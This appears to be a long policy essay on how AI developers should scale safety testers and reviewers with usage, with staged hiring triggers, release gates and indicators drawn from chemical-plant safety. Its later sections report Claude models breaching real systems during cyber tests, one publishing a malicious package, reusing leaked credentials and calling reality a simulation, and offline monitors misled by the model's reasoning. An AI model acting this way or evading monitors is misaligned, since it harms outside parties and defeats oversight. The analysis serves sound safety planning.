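According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires developers to give the people who manage risk the staff, money, computing power and access to information that their responsibilities demand. Evaluators should also have adequate time for their tests. Under the code, developers should run lighter tests at points they define themselves, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They must also revisit their risk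 assessment if a change, such as a new tool or a different pattern of use, seriously undermines their earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

User access is the closest of these to deployment volume, but the developer decides how much wider access must become before it tests again. The word "adequate" has a similar weakness because it gives outsiders no number to check, although it lets the required capacity change with the workload, which a fixed share can't do. Its effect depends largely on how hard the Commission presses for evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls, since 2 August 2026.

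Opinions can differ widely on how much testing time is enough. In the survey for the *AI Safety Index*, two developers reported that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. That is less than half the time Google's red-team exercises typically take.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and Anthropic would start with the evaluators' access. They would have the same access as employees and could check whether staff followed safety practices, report incidents and examine models during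 training. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes both promises but mentions no number of evaluators, hours or share of the budget for either.

In October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval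 to publish.

METR sent six people, equal to 5% of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic. Anthropic is not reported to have promised that the number will grow. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

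Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but a random sample may be enough. If they drew 300 internal safety decisions at random from a complete list and found no serious fault in any, the rule of three would let them be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of all such decisions had one. This holds whether the company had made 3,000 decisions or 30,000. At four hours per decision, the review would take the six of them five weeks. Krell's objection is much stronger for rare, severe problems, which such a sample would probably miss, and for decisions that never reach the list.

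How complete the list is depends on how much access evaluators get, and the companies may already be giving less than they promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitment but judged in December that the companies were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because they had trade secrets to protect.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Amodei also promises that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The delay gives testers some time before a new model starts to speed up work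 on its successor, but no additional staff or compute.

### Too few people or too many

A fixed share can fail even when the developer defines it well and keeps to it. Suppose the developer in the staffing example has 1,000 employees and needs 25 of them for testing and review, so it promises to keep 2.5% of its staff on this work. The table applies the workload formula to two possible years, again with invented numbers.

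| Situation | Employees | Hours of work | Staff needed | Staff under a 2.5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1,000 | 40,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Flags double, internal runs grow tenfold, few new employees | 1,100 | 78,000 | 49 | 27 or 28 |
| Flags rise by 20%, sales hiring doubles the workforce | 2,000 | 44,000 | 27 or 28 | 50 |

In the second row, the developer keeps its promise but has little more than half the people it needs. This case is more worrying because AI companies increasingly use their own models instead of hiring, so use and internal runs can grow much faster than staff. If the company cut its workforce by a fifth, the fixed share would also let it cut the safety team by a fifth, even though flags would continue to arrive.

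In the third row, the developer has about 22 more people than the formula requires. They could build better graders, look for new kinds of failure, or do long-term safety research, which the formula leaves out. But a company that has to hire 25 testers because it hired 1,000 salespeople will be tempted to reclassify some of the salespeople as testers.

A developer can avoid the worst of both cases by using the share as a minimum and the workload as the target:

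staff = the larger of (share × employees) and (hours of work ÷ 1,600)

The minimum should be low enough that it rarely determines hiring. At 1.5%, it would be 15 people in the base year, 16 or 17 in the second row and 30 in the third. The workload would then determine staffing in the first two cases, and the surplus in the third would shrink to two or three people. The minimum would mainly protect the team from managers who want to cut it or who underestimate its work. It would not help with a sudden rise in flags, because the developer would still have to notice the rise and hire people before the backlog built up.

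## Staged plans: thresholds, lead times and release gates

A staged plan is meant to get new staff in place before a backlog builds up. The developer decides in advance how much work its current team can handle, what workload below that limit will trigger recruiting, and what it will hold back if the new staff aren't ready in time.

### The parts of a plan

The plan divides expected growth into stages, each with enough capacity for a certain load. For every stage, the developer names a measure to watch, a trigger (the value of that measure at which it must act), the capacity it will add, a deadline, and an owner responsible for meeting it. The developer also writes down what happens if the capacity comes late. Often that will be a release gate, a rule that a launch or expansion waits until stated conditions are met.

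The table shows a complete, illustrative plan for a company that sells AI agents. All its numbers are invented. Load means the hours of review that a week's flags require, averaged over four weeks. Each reviewer provides about 31 hours a week, averaged over the year. The company expects use to double every 14 months and needs six months to recruit and train people.

| Stage | Capacity, hours a week | Trigger: load, hours a week | Capacity to add | Deadline | Owner | If capacity is late |
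|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 295 | 200 hours (7 people) | 6 months | head of review | no new customers |
| 2 | 600 | 445 | 300 hours (10 people) | 6 months | head of safety | no new customers, and a cap on each customer's agent runs |
| 3 | 900 | 665 | 450 hours (15 people) | 6 months | chief executive | as in stage 2, and no new agent features |
| Every new model | 3,000 hours of red-teaming per release | company sets a launch date | any hours still missing | before launch | head of red-teaming | launch waits |

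The last row is tied to releases instead of load. From stage 2, the developer caps existing customers' usage as well as turning away new customers, because existing customers could otherwise multiply their agent runs. The owners are posts rather than named people, so the duty stays assigned when someone leaves, as Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI.

### When hiring has to start

New staff have to be productive by the time the load fills the existing capacity. The lead time L is the time between the trigger and that moment. If the load doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the lead time, so the developer must start hiring when

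load × 2^(L/D) = capacity

or, put as a share of capacity,

load ÷ capacity = 2^(−L/D)

With a lead time of six months and a doubling time of 14 months, the share of capacity is 2^(−0.43), or about 74%, and the triggers in the specimen plan are based on this figure. Capacity here means the load a team can handle with acceptable waits, so the 110 reviewers in the earlier queueing example have a capacity of 100.

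| Doubling time | Lead time 1 month | Lead time 3 months | Lead time 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months (ChatGPT's users) | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 3.2 months (Anthropic's run rate) | 81% | 52% | 27% |
| 2.5 months (hypothetical) | 76% | 44% | 19% |

A request for more reviewers looks prudent when 74% of the existing team's hours are in use, but at 19%, few finance departments would agree without a rule they had accepted beforehand. Recruiting specialists may also take longer than six months, as the FDA's slow hiring suggests.

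The same factor determines the size of each hiring round. When the new hires start work, the load has just reached the old capacity. To finish one round before starting the next, the developer must multiply the team by at least 2^(L/D) in each round. This factor is 1.35 in the slow case, 3.7 at the pace of Anthropic's revenue and 5.3 when use doubles every 2.5 months, which would expand a team of 100 to about 530. With smaller rounds, the developer has to start the second and third before the first round's hires begin work.

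The time it takes to train reviewers may limit how fast the team can grow. If each experienced reviewer can train one newcomer every three months (an invented rate), the team can't double faster than every three months. A workload that doubles every 2.5 months will eventually outgrow the team, however early the developer starts.

### Slack, reserves and gates

A developer growing that fast can keep many more reviewers on staff than it currently needs. The extra reviewers can do other work as long as they can drop it within days.

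A cheaper option is a reserve of employees in other jobs whom the developer has already trained to review flags and cleared to see them. Calling them up might take a month instead of six, which would raise the trigger in the fastest case from 19% to 76%. But the reserve has to last until permanent staff arrive. To cover six months, it must be about 35% as large as the team in the slow case and more than four times as large in the fastest. A reserve the same size as the team would last only 2.5 months in the fastest case.

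Automation can shorten the lead time for some red-teaming. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated system for finding jailbreaks took 24 to 48 hours, while its bug bounties on biological weapons took weeks to months. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of filters. Anthropic ran the test itself on one kind of harm and promised a fuller account. Automating the search for jailbreaks could still leave a shortage of people who can judge flags from live use.

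A release gate slows growth in the load rather than speeding up hiring. If capacity arrives two months late and the gate holds use level until then, a developer in the slow case forgoes growth of about 10%, while one whose use doubles every 3.2 months forgoes 54%. Gates therefore hold back the fastest-growing companies most, and these companies both need gates most and will be under the greatest pressure to ignore them.

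Before stopping a release entirely, a developer can restrict the product in smaller ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed interim measures for when a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready, including blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model in a particular field and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Blocking responses or switching models reduces the review team's work, but more sensitive monitoring could overload an understaffed team because it raises more flags.

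### Step size and uncertain growth

Economists studied this problem long before AI. Manne (1961), in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*, asked how much spare capacity a company should build into a new plant when demand keeps rising. A big plant costs less per unit of capacity, but the company pays for the spare part before anyone uses it. In his simplest case demand grows by the same amount each year, and a plant that covers x years of growth costs an amount proportional to x^a, with a below 1. At an interest rate r, the cheapest plant satisfies

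a = r × x ÷ (e^(r × x) − 1)

With a = 0.7 and interest at 10%, the company should build for nearly seven years of growth at a time. Hiring offers smaller savings from scale. If a = 0.95, so that training twice as many people costs 93% more, the company should hire for about one year of growth at a time. AI use has grown much faster than the steady increments Manne assumed, so his figures don't apply directly. The comparison is still a reason to add reviewers in small, frequent rounds and to take bigger steps for things with high fixed costs, such as a new monitoring system. Manne also found that uncertain growth is a reason to build larger.

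Ryan's *Capacity Expansion for Random Exponential Demand Growth with Lead Times* (2004) adds a delay between ordering capacity and receiving it. It models demand as a random path around an exponential trend and requires the company to limit shortages during the lead time. As with the trigger above, the company starts to expand when demand reaches a fixed proportion of capacity, including capacity already on order. That proportion is lower when growth is less predictable.

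In a simplified calculation with random growth, a trigger of 74% leaves the team short about half the time, because use is as likely to be above the trend as below it. To reduce the chance of a shortage to 5% when the new staff arrive, the developer multiplies the trigger by e^(−1.645 × σ × √L), where σ is the typical random deviation in one month's growth and L is the lead time in months. If σ is 5% and L is six, the factor is 0.82 and the trigger falls from 74% to 61%. In the specimen plan, the first trigger would drop from 295 hours a week to about 240.

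Both approaches need a forecast of growth, which companies often get wrong. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) offers a method for planners who don't trust their forecasts, and illustrates it with water management in the Netherlands. The planners map several sequences of actions and work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goal. They then monitor "signposts", such as river flow, and change course when one reaches a trigger value. An AI developer could use the growth rate as a signpost. Once the load doubles faster than the company can train people, more hiring rounds won't help, and the plan should switch to a release gate immediately instead of waiting for a deadline to pass.

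### False alarms and standing down

A trick that spreads among users for a few days can push the load past the trigger without lasting growth. The four-week average in the specimen plan filters out most such spikes, but it lags the current load by about two weeks. This puts the average about 2% below the current load in the slow case and about 10% below it at a 3.2-month doubling time. The developer should add those two weeks to the lead time when it sets the trigger.

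False alarms do little harm as long as use keeps growing. If the developer starts a hiring round when the true load is 10% below the trigger, the new staff arrive about two months early in the slow case and two weeks early if load doubles every 3.2 months. A missed alarm leaves a backlog of unreviewed flags. This difference is a good reason to set triggers low, but a weaker one if growth may have ended, because the extra staff would then stay surplus. A developer can limit that risk by advertising posts and vetting candidates at a lower warning level and signing contracts only at the trigger.

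The threshold for cutting capacity needs to be well below the one for adding it. After a round that enlarges the team by half, the load is 67% of the new capacity, so a rule that allowed cuts whenever the load was below 70% would let the developer dismiss people in the week they started. In the slow case, it would be safer to allow cuts only after the load has stayed below about 50% for two consecutive quarters. If each round multiplies the team by 5.3, the threshold has to be below 19%.

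The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) allowed a model to move to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or the dangerous information became more widely available. Availability through other companies' language models didn't count, because developers could then have justified each other's lower standards.

Anthropic also described a more recent case in its October 2026 update. It had checked a sample of its training data and rewards against its published principles for Claude, found nothing that other reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. A later re-run again flagged nothing. Repeating a discontinued check occasionally is a sensible way to test whether dropping it is still justified.

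### Triggers in Anthropic's policy

Company frameworks and law already include several triggers. Most set off testing or legal duties, and very few mention staff.

In 2023 Anthropic set a release gate by promising to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Tests were due after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, and every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early policy also specified using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities in tests and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. The buffer works like the trigger point for hiring. If effective compute grew fourfold between tests, a sixfold margin at one test would still be 1.5-fold at the next.

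Anthropic had trouble following these rules within a year. It completed one set of evaluations three days late, and its tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the calendar trigger to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. It also replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with general requirements because it considered the science too immature for precise ones.

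The 2025 version contained the closest thing to a staffing trigger. Once a model crossed certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to meet a stricter security standard, which it expected to take "roughly 5-10% of employees". However, those employees would do security and related work, and Anthropic did not commit to the figure. If safeguards were late and interim measures couldn't compensate, the company would withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete its weights.

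Version 3, from February 2026, loosened the link between thresholds and consequences. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It sets public safety goals but calls them nonbinding. It promises to delay development or deployment only in specified competitive situations. For instance, if it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. A designated officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't specify an amount.

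Anthropic's new policy has a table column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and usage matters in one of its rows, which covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have broad access to sensitive assets. Anthropic does not specify how many agents or runs would meet this threshold. When it is met, Anthropic describes risks and monitoring in its reports.

### OpenAI, the EU and Illinois

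OpenAI's triggers are based on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that frequent model updates call for automated evaluations that can keep pace, alongside deeper checks by experts. This rightly ties this testing to the number of updates, but OpenAI didn't say how many experts the deeper checks need.

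*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and it began rewriting the framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The pause shows that a gate can delay a major project at a leading developer, though a response prepared in advance might have made the delay shorter.

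The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, its first such designation of an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The service has four months to comply, according to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission). It must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) lists further duties, including annual independent audits and a risk assessment before OpenAI adds any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.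 The Act also requires an internal compliance team with sufficient resources, but doesn't specify a number of testers or reviewers.

ChatGPT was far past the threshold by then. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Lawyers still had to settle whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. The compliance deadline falls about 14 months after the disclosure, long enough for ChatGPT's worldwide use to double at its estimated pace. A developer setting its own threshold should therefore define the product it covers as carefully as the number.

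Penalties can take longer still. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu two years after designating it. The extra duties that come with designation can also be lifted. PPC Land reports that the Commission ended its designation of the adult site Stripchat in May 2025, and the duties lapsed four months later.

Illinois's SB 315 uses revenue to determine which AI developers have duties under it. Revenue is easy to verify, but a growing developer crosses a single threshold only once. Anthropic and OpenAI can double in size again without crossing another threshold, and so can ChatGPT, which is already at 3.5 times the EU's threshold.

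| Trigger | What sets it off | Testing | Duties or restrictions | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 1 and 2 | capability growth or elapsed time | new evaluations | stronger safeguards; pause or withdrawal if late | 5–10% on security expected in 2025 |
| Anthropic, version 3 | elapsed time or a much more capable model | new risk analysis | public report; delay in some competitive situations | no figure |
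| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical capability | more frequent tests as updates speed up | safeguards before deployment or during development | no figure |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | risk assessments and audits | yes | compliance team, no figure |
| Illinois SB 315 | revenue | no usage-based schedule | yes | no figure |

No AI developer is known to have published a plan that ties its number of safety testers or reviewers to how much people use its products. The parts of such a plan exist separately. The EU has a threshold based on users, and Anthropic's earlier policies had deadlines and consequences for missing them. One of those policies also included a staffing estimate.

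### The case against binding plans

Anthropic's experience supports the complaint that binding rules are too rigid. Teams rushed their tests to meet a three-month deadline, and the capability thresholds were hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed them. Its studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

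Much of this difficulty comes from measuring capabilities. Whether a model could help a novice make a weapon is a hard scientific question, while developers can simply record how many hours of review last month's flags required. A workload trigger can therefore be firmer than a capability trigger. It should still leave the testing methods open and set dates for revising the thresholds. If the developer can raise a threshold only before the load comes near it, and must publish the reason, it keeps some flexibility but cannot cancel a hiring round that has become inconvenient.

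Gaming is harder to prevent, and well-chosen indicators make it more difficult but probably never impossible. A review team's load falls if someone makes the monitor less sensitive, and the EU's threshold relies on user numbers supplied by the companies. An outside auditor could check the logs, and the developer could track a second measure that the safety team doesn't control. If agent runs double while flags stay level, either the product has become safer or the monitor is missing more, and someone should find out which before the company skips a hiring round.

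The objection that matters most to companies is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses for safety while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep.

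That argument is about pausing, but most of a staged plan is about hiring. A hundred surplus reviewers at $1 million each a year would cost a little over $8 million a month. Anthropic's annual run rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026, which is more than $800 million a month in sales. If a gate would have delayed even a small part of that growth, hiring early to avoid the delay would have cost less than the lost sales. Competition therefore gives a fast-growing developer a commercial reason to hire reviewers before they are needed, if it believes the gate would actually stop a release.

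A company that doubts it would close the gate on all customers should promise something smaller that it will actually do, such as capping the agent runs of its newest accounts. Anthropic's record suggests that firm requirements get work done. It says its old policy pushed it to develop the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Under the nonbinding goals that followed, it finished its red-teaming project more than two months early, but it also moved one security deadline from May to September 2026 after diverting the people and money to other security work. That may well have been the right decision for security research. But if a review queue's load doubled every 3.2 months, a similar delay would let it more than double before help arrived.

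## Leading and lagging indicators as triggers

The specimen plan adds reviewers when the hours needed to review a week's flags pass a set level. A developer could instead tie its triggers to other measures, such as traffic forecasts or incident counts, and the choice affects how much warning it gets. Leading indicators, such as the age of the review backlog, change before harm occurs, while lagging indicators, such as the number of incidents, change only after harm or failure. The distinction is central to safety work in the chemical industry, where specialists have argued for years about what it means.

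### How chemical plants measure safety

HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) is the British safety regulator's guide for plants that handle dangerous substances. It recommends "dual assurance", which means giving every critical safeguard both a leading and a lagging indicator.

For inspection and maintenance, the company first decides what outcome it wants, such as no critical equipment failing because of wear. The lagging indicator counts such failures. The company then identifies the activities that outcome depends on and gives each a leading indicator, such as the share of equipment inspected on schedule. Senior managers set the tolerance, the point at which they want to be told about a deviation. HSE advises against letting the person responsible for the activity set it.

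Leading and lagging indicators can disagree. If inspections are on schedule but equipment keeps failing, the safeguard probably doesn't work. If inspections are late and nothing fails, the company is probably measuring the wrong activity.

The American Petroleum Institute's RP 754 standard sorts events into a four-tier pyramid. Tier 1 covers larger leaks of dangerous material, and Tier 2 covers smaller ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as pressure rising past a safe limit, and Tier 4 covers lapses in routine discipline, such as overdue inspections. Chemical Processing's *Bolster Your Lead Process Safety Metrics* describes the top two tiers as lagging and the bottom two as leading. The pyramid is based on the assumption that the many small events at the bottom are statistically related to the few disasters at the top. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) traces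 this assumption to research on workplace injuries and points out that nobody has shown that it holds for major accidents in process plants.

### Why the line is blurred

*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) showed that even HSE's guide applies the labels "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. A company can count alarm tests done on schedule, alarms that failed a test, and alarms that failed in use. Under the guide's formal definition, a failed test is a leading indicator, but one of its examples of a lagging indicator includes failed tests.

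Hopkins concluded that the labels "leading" and "lagging" hardly matter. Indicators are meant to show how well safeguards work, so a company needs to count events that happen often enough to form a rate. Deaths are a good indicator for an industry that has many of them, but not for a single plant that can go years without one. He would count failures in use wherever they are common enough, and otherwise move to earlier events only as far as needed to get a rate.

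His paper appeared in a special issue of *Safety Science* with more than 20 contributions. According to Mazri, some respondents defended the distinction but disagreed about its meaning, while others wanted to move on to more pressing topics. Mazri also reports that Hopkins (2009), in *Reply to comments*, separated definitions of leading and lagging relative to a particular safeguard from those relative to the leak itself.

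*A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012) describes two of the replies: Hale's, that a company must understand causal links to know where to act, and Grote's, that predicting safety from any set of indicators takes sound knowledge of cause and effect. This is a gap in Hopkins's position, because a frequent event is easy to chart but useless as a warning if it has little to do with the harm.

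Evidence linking leading indicators to lagging ones is thin even in the process industry, which has decades of data. Bellamy and Sol cite a study of petroleum installations in which safety barrier test results did not correlate significantly with leaks. In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) found little empirical research and no demonstrated connection between leading and lagging indicators. AI developers therefore can't borrow a proven set of indicators from that industry.

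Companies can also have a good indicator and ignore it. Before the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, leaks and other losses of containment there rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to Hopkins, but the company paid little attention. Its bonuses depended partly on the rate of personal injuries such as falls, which was a third of the industry average.

### Four tests for a trigger

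Hopkins's argument suggests choosing a trigger according to the decision it will inform, because the same indicator can be leading for one decision and lagging for another. The age of the review backlog is a leading indicator of harm, since harmful activity can continue for longer when a flag goes unreviewed for longer. But it is a lagging indicator for hiring, because by the time it rises, the team is already too small, and new reviewers may need six months to become productive.

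A trigger should therefore change early enough to leave time for the action it sets off. It should also predict harm, vary little by chance, and be hard to game. Hopkins is most worried about gaming when companies measure activity. A manager can in good conscience train more people by shortening the course, but would have to be somewhat dishonest to understate equipment failures. A review team could likewise clear its backlog by spending two minutes on each flag instead of ten.

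*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different division for advanced AI. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measure how dangerous the situation is, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach a stated level. As a hypothetical example, once a model solves half the tasks in a hacking test, its filters must block 99% of a fixed set of attacks. This division avoids the argument about leading and lagging indicators and makes clear what each measure is for.

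The table applies the four tests to eight possible indicators and classes each as a measure of risk or control. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Indicator | Kind | How early it moves | Link to harm | Noise | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast traffic | risk | months ahead | weak | high | choose a low forecast |
| Planned releases | risk | weeks or months ahead | moderate | low, though dates slip | call a release an update |
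| Backlog age | control | days after a team falls behind | moderate | low in a large queue | close flags unread |
| Testing days per release | control | before launch | moderate | low, but few data points | count idle days |
| Share of flags reviewed | control | within days | weak alone | low | make the monitor less sensitive |
| Benchmark saturation | risk | often before launch | indirect | low | pick a harder or easier test |
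| User reports | risk | hours or days after launch | varies by harm | high | make reporting difficult |
| Incidents | both | after harm | direct | high when few | define incidents narrowly, or don't look |

None of the eight indicators passes every test. Only forecast traffic and planned releases reliably change early enough to trigger hiring. Both are weakly linked to harm, but that matters less for hiring because a hiring trigger has to predict workload. Traffic forecasts are often wrong, so the developer should update them with the actual load.

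Backlog age rises quickly when reviewers fall behind, which makes it a good trigger for calling up trained reserves. In the earlier example of 95 reviewers with enough work for 100, a new flag faced a wait of almost nine hours after one week. The developer should track the age of the oldest flags as well as the average, because a team under pressure may clear the easy cases first.

Benchmark saturation occurs when models score so close to the maximum on a test that the test can no longer measure improvement. Saturation is a reason to write harder tests, but it is weak evidence of how many reviewers a developer needs. For chemical plants, Bellamy and Sol similarly recommend looking for new indicators or stricter targets when an indicator is always on target.

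### Why incident counts react slowly

Incidents have the most direct link to harm, but small counts vary a great deal by chance. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of exactly k in one month follows the Poisson distribution:

chance of k incidents = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Suppose a developer averages four incidents a month and sets an alarm to go off in any month with nine or more. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm in a given month is about 2%, or one every four years. If the true rate doubles to eight, the alarm goes off in 41% of months, so the average wait is nearly two and a half months (1 ÷ 0.41). About 20 incidents occur in that time, ten more than at the old rate.

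The table compares this alarm with three others. All the rates are invented.

| Average rate before and after | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of an alarm after doubling | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 8 a month | 9 in a month | 2% of months | 41% a month | 2.5 months |
| 4, then 8 a month | 7 in a month | 11% of months | 69% a month | 1.5 months |
| 40, then 80 a month | 54 in a month | 2% of months | over 99% a month | 1 month |
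| 0.5, then 1 a year | 2 in a year | 9% of years | 26% a year | almost 4 years |

Lowering the alarm threshold from nine to seven gives warning about a month sooner but produces more than one false alarm a year. Having more events to count helps much more. At 40 events a month, a doubling is almost certain to set off the alarm in the first month, with no more false alarms than before. This supports Hopkins's argument for counting minor failures, as long as they share causes with the serious ones. A count is practically useless as an alarm for severe incidents that happen once every two years.

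The incident count also doubles when use doubles, even if the model is no less safe. The raw count still works as a hiring trigger, because twice as many incidents need roughly twice as much investigation. To decide whether a model has become less safe, the developer should instead count incidents per million messages or agent runs.

### What testers sensed at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

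Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled their concern, and it decided to go ahead. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw the update on Monday. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

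User approval was a particularly poor indicator here because people tend to like flattery. A measure that looks better as the harm grows is worse than a noisy one, because more data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

The testers' unease was the earliest warning, but it is hard to turn into a trigger because OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happens with most releases, developers would soon abandon a rule that every objection stops a launch.

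Bellamy and Sol describe a safety exercise in which a team of employees listed what made them uncomfortable about process safety and had to give an example of how each weakness had created a risk. As a compromise, an AI developer could similarly ask any tester who objects to provide a few conversations that show the problem. The developer would then have to test for that behaviour before launch. A false alarm would lead to a few days of testing instead of a cancelled release.

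### What Anthropic found late

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that, by the company's own account, the earliest breach happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw no evidence that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

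The delay turned out to be longer, about seven months. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, which dated from January and which it had found in August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed this breach because it overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Staff came across those tests while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search selected. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

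A monthly chart of these breaches would have shown zero for the first half of 2026. The waiting times above assume that the developer learns of each incident in the month it happens, so any delay in detection lengthens them.

Anthropic also admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used login details that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.

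Earlier tests had shown milder versions of the same faults. One Claude model had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business exercise, and another had searched recklessly for users' login details. Anthropic had published both findings, but its tests had not shown how far a model might take these tendencies. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

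Anthropic has since built such tests. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These actions happen often enough to measure as a rate, as Hopkins recommends. It is less certain how well the rate predicts real harm, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the breaches. The live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught them reliably. The offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. A team relying on the offline monitors could therefore have reviewed 100% of their flags and still missed this case.

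Much simpler indicators, which don't depend on working out what a model believes, might have given warning. Anthropic believes that the breaches would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Following HSE's method, a developer could treat isolation as the safeguard and count the runs that reach the internet as its lagging indicator. The leading indicator would be the share of test environments where someone had checked before the run that attempts to connect to the internet failed.

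### Hiring early, restricting on evidence

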